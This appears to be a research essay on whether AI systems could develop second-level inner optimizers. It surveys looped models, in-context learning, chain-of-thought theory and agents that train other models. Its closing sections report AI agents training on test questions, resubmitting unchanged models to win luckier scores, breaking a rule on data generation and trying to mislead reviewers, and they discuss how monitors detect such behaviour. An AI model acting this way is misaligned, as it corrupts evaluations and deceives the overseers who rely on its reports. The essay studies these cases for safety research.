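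The gains from looping can also level off quickly. *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) reports estimated scores for Koi-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters that can run with one to four loops. The scores are on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Loops | Estimated score | Reduction in length of written output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | – |
| 2 | 26 | 21.8% |
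| 3 | 28 | 29.5% |
| 4 | 29 | 32.7% |

With four loops, Koi-4B scored three points higher than Gemma4-26B-A4B, which has about 6.5 times as many total parameters. Koi-4B's shorter outputs are consistent with the loops replacing some of the reasoning it would otherwise write out.

The small gain from the fourth loop may mean that a first search would benefit little from more steps, in which case a network might do better to use them to find a different method. It may also mean that the loops have nothing useful left to do. The scores don't measure what the loops compute, and better reasoning doesn't have to involve search. For example, a second loop lets a model retrieve facts from its early layers again, which could help it answer a question that combines two facts.

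Recurrence doesn't seem to have much advantage beyond the depth it adds. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* cites earlier findings that looped models reach a lower loss than ordinary ones with the same number of parameters and the same data. It also cites a finding that, at the same computational depth, more recurrence makes performance worse when developers can choose the best model size and amount of data. Guez and colleagues had seen something similar in Sokoban. On medium-difficulty levels, nine separate layers run once per move eventually solved 94 percent, compared with 91.5 percent for three layers run three times. Reusing layers saves weights, but when a network can have more weights, training seems to do better with specialized layers. This weakens the compression argument even for networks that can loop.

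Other methods let a model reason in its activations by adding positions to the sequence. Pause tokens are placeholders that carry no information of their own. Coconut, from Hao and colleagues, feeds the model's final activations back in as the next input instead of turning them into a word. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) groups these methods together because both lengthen the context, unlike its own design, which repeats a core of layers. For nested search, it matters that each of Coconut's added positions depends on the finished result of the one before, whereas a transformer can process all its pause tokens in parallel.

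| Change | More working memory | Longer serial chain |
|---|---|---|
| Longer prompt | Yes | No |
| Pause tokens | Yes | No |
| Repeated layers | No | Yes |
| Coconut | Yes | Yes |

Coconut therefore supplies both of the things a second level needs. The repeated core in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* has a different feature that could help, a signal to the layers indicating the current repetition. The same weights could in principle select a method in early repetitions and run it in later ones. That would be a second level only if the method were itself a search that the network had assembled at runtime.

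### Learning to learn within a prompt

A model given several tasks in one prompt resembles the network that Hubinger and colleagues thought hypothetical, since it can carry information from one task to the next. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) asked whether carrying information over in this way makes a model better at learning. They gave a version of GPT-3 up to five tasks in one prompt without changing its weights.

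In one experiment, each task was a different "machine" that turned an input into an output by a straight-line rule with some noise. GPT-3 saw up to four examples from each machine before its last prediction for that machine. The lines were mostly chosen to slope downwards, because GPT-3 was strongly biased towards rising ones. Its predictions improved with more examples from the same machine, and also with more machines. After two machines, it was biased towards falling lines instead.

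A second experiment used imaginary casinos, each with two slot machines and ten plays. GPT-3 chose better in later casinos, and after four of them it did as well as always picking the machine with the best results so far. Its estimate of a machine's average reward fell from 545 points before the first casino to about 6.5 by the end, much closer to the true average of 0. It also became more consistent in choosing the machine that seemed better.

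The effect carried over to prediction tasks from 42 real datasets, where GPT-3 came to match Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method. Most of the improvement was in the guess it made on a task before seeing any examples from that task, partly because it had learned what range of answers to expect. Earlier tasks helped more when they resembled the current one. GPT-4 showed the same effect but performed slightly worse overall.

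Coda-Forno and colleagues describe this as in-context learning improving itself recursively, which sounds like a learner that builds a better learner. But a single learner with better expectations would produce most of the same results. Suppose that a model estimates the slope of $y = wx$ by

$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i + \lambda\mu}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \lambda},$$

where $\mu$ is the slope it expects in advance and $\lambda$ is how strongly it holds to that expectation. Three earlier machines had slopes of −1, −2 and −3. The next has a slope of −3, and its first example is (1, −3). With $\lambda = 1$, the estimates are these:

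| Expected slope | Estimate before any example | Estimate after one example |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu = 0$ (no earlier tasks) | 0 | −1.5 |
| $\mu = -2$ (the average of earlier tasks) | −2 | −2.5 |

The two rows use the same formula with one number changed. The model learns faster from the new machine, but by the same method.

The more consistent gambling is harder to explain by better expectations alone, but they may still be the cause. Coda-Forno and colleagues inferred GPT-3's strategy by comparing its choices with estimates that a standard formula derived from the payouts so far, not with GPT-3's own expectations. A fixed strategy with better expectations could therefore look like a new strategy. Even if the strategy did change, choosing the better-looking machine more often is a small adjustment that doesn't require a new search procedure.

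*MetaICL* (2021) describes an earlier method that improves in-context learning by training a model's weights on a large collection of tasks. In meta-in-context learning, the improvement happens at runtime, which is also when a second-level optimizer would have to arise. To produce one, meta-in-context learning would have to yield a new search, and a better expectation about slopes or payouts falls well short of that.

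Longer contexts could help by providing more evidence. A handful of solved problems may not contain enough information to pick out one of 100,000 possible procedures, but hundreds probably would.

### What would settle the question

A test in Sokoban would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could train the recurrent network on boards of many sizes, so that it would benefit from extending routes more strongly on large ones, and then check how it sets that strength. A fixed rule based on board size would be a heuristic learned in training. If the network instead tried several strengths on an unfamiliar board and kept the one that worked best, it would be selecting a search procedure at runtime, which would be a weak form of a second level.

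For language models, better scores on later tasks can't settle the matter, because a learner that appears to have switched methods may only have updated its expectations about which of its existing methods applies. A stronger test would present the puzzles with unfamiliar rules as a series, all requiring one search method that was absent from training. The solutions would share only the method for finding them, so expectations about the answers wouldn't help. A looped model would keep its state, or its context, from one puzzle to the next. If it had found a method, it should need fewer loops on later puzzles, and this improvement should disappear when experimenters replace the carried-over state with one from puzzles that require a different method.

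Varying the number of loops would also help distinguish a second search from a longer first one. If extra loops only prolong a search that training built, they should help about as much on the tenth puzzle as on the first. If the network uses them to find a method, they should help most on the early puzzles, and much less once it has found one that works.

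## Whether scratchpad reasoning and tools make a further level likely

A language model that reasons in writing can take more serial steps than one forward pass allows, because each token it writes is fed back in at the first layer. If it can also run code, it can use a program to do a search. The limit on serial steps was one of the strongest reasons to doubt that a second level would arise inside a single pass. Without that limit, the likelihood of a second level depends mostly on whether models use the extra steps to find optimizers.

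### Serial depth from generated text

Writing to a scratchpad adds serial depth, as recurrence does. If each token depends on the one before, an 80-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens can run up to 800,000 layers in sequence. The illustrative three-level search, which needed 210 layers, would take three tokens.

The model can carry only limited information from one pass to the next, though. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the choice of one token conveys less than 17 bits, while one layer's activations for a single token take up 131,072 bits in a network 8,192 numbers wide at 16-bit precision. The model can also use stored activations from earlier tokens, but each layer can draw only on those from lower layers. This favours short procedures, because a search procedure that the model finds and then runs over many passes would have to be passed on largely in words, much as the design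 of a brain has to be passed on through DNA.

Long searches in text need error checking as well as enough space, because errors build up. A model that carries out each written step correctly 99.9 percent of the time completes 1,000 steps without a mistake in about 37 percent of attempts, and 10,000 steps in fewer than one attempt in 20,000.

### What the theorems establish

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out which problems a transformer can solve when the number of tokens it may write grows with its input length $n$.

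| Tokens the model may write | Example for $n = 1{,}000$ | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | About 10 | At most those that need a logarithmic amount of memory |
| Proportional to $n$ | 1,000 | Among others, any that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | 1,000,000 for $n^2$ | Exactly those in P |

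P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token per machine step. A logarithmic number of tokens adds little computational power, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem for which it would help.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion for networks that calculate with a fixed number of digits. Such a network can compute anything that a Boolean circuit of $T$ gates can if it writes $T$ steps, but without written steps it can't even solve every problem in TC⁰.

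These results imply that a scratchpad can hold a second level. Running a given program for a limited number of steps is a problem in P, so some transformer could write down candidate search programs, work through each on a few examples, and run the best one on a new problem. If it tested 100 programs for 500 steps each, it would write 50,000 tokens before the final run.

Both proofs establish that suitable weights exist, but neither shows that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also needs an idealized form of attention and a slightly altered normalization step, and they expect a polynomial number of passes through a large model to be impractical. Li, Liu and colleagues did train small transformers on synthetic tasks, including three that theorists believe are inherently serial, such as squaring a number repeatedly. Shallow networks learned these tasks when they could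 write out intermediate steps, but without them networks needed many layers or failed. The training data contained the correct steps, so the experiment doesn't show that a model rewarded only for its final answers would invent a way of searching for search methods.

### Proposing, checking and backtracking in text

Some researchers reconstruct the search in a model's written reasoning. *ReJump*, a coding scheme from 2025, classifies each move in the text as derivation, verification or backtracking. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the whole tree of possibilities. A language model labels each step, for example as deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, checking something or ruling it out. An ordinary program then adds the step to the tree and works out whether a correct solution is still reachable from there.

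They applied this to Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, on three types of puzzle. In the 24 Game, where the player combines numbers to make 24, the model tried one combination after another from the same starting point. In logic puzzles, it followed a long chain of deductions and occasionally split into cases. In planning problems, it rarely branched.

The 24 Game is a fairly clear case of optimization by the strict definition, since the model writes down candidates and compares them with a stated target. The search is not very effective. On every task, the model's checks caught fewer than a third of the steps that its earlier results did not support, and rechecking changed the verdict less than 5 percent of the time. Between a sixth and a third of the failed attempts contained a correct solution at some point. Experts who reviewed the labels confirmed 78 percent of the steps marked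 as unsupported but only 32 percent of those marked as underthinking, so the findings on unsupported steps are more reliable than any count of how often the model gives up too early.

Weak checking would be a serious obstacle to a second level. Suppose that one in ten of the search programs a model generates works, and that its checks accept every working program but reject only a third of the others. Out of 100 programs, the checks would accept 10 that work and 60 that don't, so an accepted program would have a 14 percent chance of working. In the earlier example, trying to assemble an inner optimizer was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 25 percent. If the model could run each program and thereby reject 95 percent of the bad ones, the chance would rise to 69 percent. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that tools matter for selecting an optimizer as well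 as for running it.

### Several voices in one chain of thought

In the puzzles, the model's candidates were numbers, facts and actions, none of which can search. Reasoning that divides into parties with different aims would be better evidence for a separate procedure with its own objective. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) report something that looks like this in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They compared the written reasoning of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with that of similar models without reasoning training, on 8,262 problems. Another language model judged whether the text contained questions and answers, changes of perspective and open conflict between views.

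After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 21 percentage points more likely to shift perspective than its counterpart's, and QwQ-32B's was 29 points more likely to contain a conflict. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence, for instance, one line of its reasoning contained a new phrase and the next contained an objection that the phrase added an idea the original didn't have. Kim and colleagues also trained small models with a reward only for correct answers and proper formatting, and conversational behaviour still increased.

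That last result shows that training on outcomes can change how a model organizes its search, but it falls well short of showing a second optimizer. A voice that objects to a phrase applies a criterion, but it needn't search for anything, and the voices appear to work on the same problem for the same reward. To count as a mesa-mesa-optimizer, a voice would need its own search and its own objective, and the model would need to have arrived at that search while reasoning. One could test for this by changing the objective stated for one voice and checking whether its later proposals, not just its tone, follow the new objective.

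None of this work reports a model devising a new search method in its scratchpad and then using it, but such a case might not show up in the labels. In the *ARBOR* scheme, a remark such as "let me try a more systematic approach" would probably count as a step with no content, even though the model might have changed its method there.

### Optimizers that run on a computer

*Alignment Problems All the Way Down* predicted that a second optimizer would most likely be a program that a model writes and runs. Since then, developers have made it routine for models to write and run programs.

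An example in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* fits the prediction closely. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't amount to a real-world training speedup.

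Every candidate in this search is a training program and therefore an optimizer, unlike the candidates in a search over moves or line slopes, so the search meets a condition that those could not. But people supplied the original optimizer and fixed the goal, the measure of success and the correctness checks in advance, so Claude is choosing a faster way to run an optimization they had already set up.

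Delegation to other agents is a weaker case for a second level than it first appears. Anthropic reports that its agents now hand hours of work to other agents, but the delegating agent usually selects instructions for a network that people have already trained. This counts as nested search, under the same convention as passing a subgoal to an existing route-finder. It would come closer to a second level if the agent designed several different subordinate agents, compared their results and kept the one that searched best.

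### Agents that train other networks

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more freedom. Each agent received a small language model that had been through only the initial stage of training, a benchmark to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on one GPU. It got no starter code, data or human help. Four base models and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations.

| System | Weighted average score |
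|---|---|
| Untrained base models, no examples in the prompt | 7.5 |
| Base models with examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Best agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | 23.2 |
| Developers' own trained versions | 51.1 |

The best agent thus gained only about five points over putting examples in the prompt. Agents did better on narrow targets. One trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89 percent on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67 percent for Google's version, which also had to be good at many other things. Later scores are somewhat higher. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists a comparison method that averaged 30.0 with one of the four base models, while the developer's version of that model scored 44.8.

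In one example of this process, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to improve Gemma-3-4B's coding. It wrote a training script that used about 200,000 examples, ran out of time, and cut the data to 20,000. The resulting model solved 29 percent of the problems. Claude then trained again on 30,000 examples and reached 37 percent after nine hours and twenty minutes.

This arrangement contains up to three optimizers. The agent compares training programs by benchmark score. Each program uses gradient descent to minimize a loss, so it is clearly an optimizer. The small model it trains may or may not search when it runs. If the agent is a mesa-optimizer, the training program is at the second level and the small model could be at a third.

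The agents added little to what people had already worked out about the optimizer. Nearly all of them used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, through standard software libraries. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight or more versions of its script for each task, and picking the best of eight counts as three bits in Hubinger and colleagues' measure. *AutoTrainess* (2026) also suggests that agents rely on human knowledge, since they did better when researchers packaged human experience of planning, data preparation, training and evaluation for them as reusable skills.

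### The automated alignment researchers

The most developed example is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 trained small models to behave better on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a method, write it up as a short paper and train the model for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator then scored the result.

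For each benchmark $b$, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Writing $S$ for that mean and $\ell_p$ for the loss that method $p$ uses, the arrangement is

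$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p} S(\theta_p), \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta_p = \arg\min_{\theta} \ell_p(\theta).$$

The agents search over programs by one criterion, and each program searches over weights by another, which is the form a second level has to take. The agents also choose the criterion for the weights. On power seeking, 95 percent of their methods trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, while on sycophancy 98 percent trained it to imitate its own non-sycophantic answers. In one test, Chen and colleagues restricted the agents' choice of objective or data and found that the choice of objective mattered more.

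The methods worked on all ten problems, and the best method for each also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the problems. The agents surpassed the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

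People still chose the problems, benchmarks, models and rules, and designed much of the outer search. The agents' software ranked methods on a leaderboard, carried each agent's notes between sessions and let the agents read one another's results. In single runs on sycophancy, removing the shared results lowered the score from 23.3 to 17.1 percent, and removing the literature survey lowered it from 29.4 to 20.7. Because people designed much of its outer search, the system resembles the chess programs in which a hand-written tree search used a network's suggestions. The agents in *PostTrainBench*, which decided for themselves what to compare and when to stop, are the better example of a learned search choosing an optimizer, even though they achieved less.

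Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65 percent on an automated behavioural audit, close to the released version's 72 percent. Sonnet 5 could choose only the data, so people supplied the second-level optimizer and Sonnet 5 shaped what it learned.

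### Is the optimizer inside the network?

On one interpretation, these training programs are mesa-mesa-optimizers, because a learned system compared several optimizers and kept one. The definition of an optimizer does not depend on which machine runs it.

On the other reading, this is ordinary tool use. A network that starts a training job on a separate GPU doesn't contain that job, just as an engineer who runs a route-planning program doesn't have a route-planner in her head. The agents got their goals from a prompt and most of their methods from published research. A script that a network was asked to write is very little evidence about what might arise unnoticed in its weights and activations.

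Both readings are right about the systems they describe, and they disagree mostly about which question to ask.

| Case | What the model's search chooses | Where the inner optimizer runs | Second level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying combinations in the 24 Game | An answer | There isn't one | No |
| Devising a search method in text and working through it | A search procedure | In the network, over many passes | Yes, and inside; no reported case |
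| Handing a task to another agent | Instructions | In a network people trained | Nested search |
| Speeding up training code | A version of an existing optimizer | On a computer | Yes in a weak sense, but outside |
| Training a small model | A training program and its data | On a computer | Yes if the agent's own search chose it, but outside |

The second row would answer the question about networks most directly, because the network itself would carry out every step of the inner search, even though the scratchpad lies outside the weights. Tools may make this case less likely, since a model that can run a program has little need to work through thousands of the program's steps in writing, with some chance of error at each.

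### What people can see of a deliberate second level

An optimizer that an agent builds on purpose is much easier to inspect than one that forms in a network's activations. Its loss function is in the code, and the computer will run that code however the agent describes it. Chen and colleagues made use of this by having one monitor read each method's code before it ran and another reject the method if the code didn't match the agent's description.

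Deliberate construction also fits the competence argument, which is that a capable optimizer creates others only to serve its own objective. Recorded cases of cheating seem consistent with this. In *PostTrainBench*, an agent running MiniMax M2.5 trained its model on the test questions, repeated ten times. The training program served the agent's objective, which was to raise the score. The divergence was one level up, between the score and what the researchers meant it to measure. The 2022 post compared a stack of optimizers to a game of telephone, in which each level's objective has less to do with the original. Chen and colleagues found a case of this when agents optimized a single benchmark instead of several, and the improvement failed to generalize.

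The agent's aims are harder to see than what its program does. Chen and colleagues used a monitor to read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, and one agent openly described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer and its reasoning revealed the plan. Written reasoning can therefore expose intentions that the agent hides from its overseers. But the count covers only what the monitor found, so it can't include plans that left no trace. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

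Written reasoning can also state a rule accurately at one point and omit it later. Two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that the rules forbade using OpenAI's service to generate training data. At around seven hours, it used the service for that purpose without mentioning the rule. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of its context. Someone who read only the later text would not have learned that the agent had known about the rule.

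A model can search without using words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a 3.5-billion-parameter looped model that answers multiple-choice questions without writing anything down. As it repeats its layers, it spreads probability over several answers, comes to favour one and then sometimes abandons it. It backtracked in 32 percent of cases, and backtracking improved its accuracy by 34 percent. A model that writes could do some of the same search between tokens and write down only the result. The finding that repeated checks almost never change Qwen3-8B's verdict would fit this, but it would also fit a model that checks badly. Li, Wang and colleagues also warn that their labels don't show why the model reasons as it does.

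None of these studies directly tests whether written reasoning matches the computation that produced it. An experimenter could test this by changing a written step, such as the recorded score of one candidate method, and checking whether the model then chooses a different method. If it doesn't, the model probably compared the methods outside the written reasoning.

The limit on layers still gives some assurance, because a large second level in an ordinary transformer would have to pass intermediate results through written tokens, so it could not be entirely hidden. But a reader might not recognize the search in those tokens, and a very small second level of six to eight steps might fit between two of them. The programs that agents write are easier to check, but those programs train another neural network, and reading the code doesn't show whether that network has learned to search.
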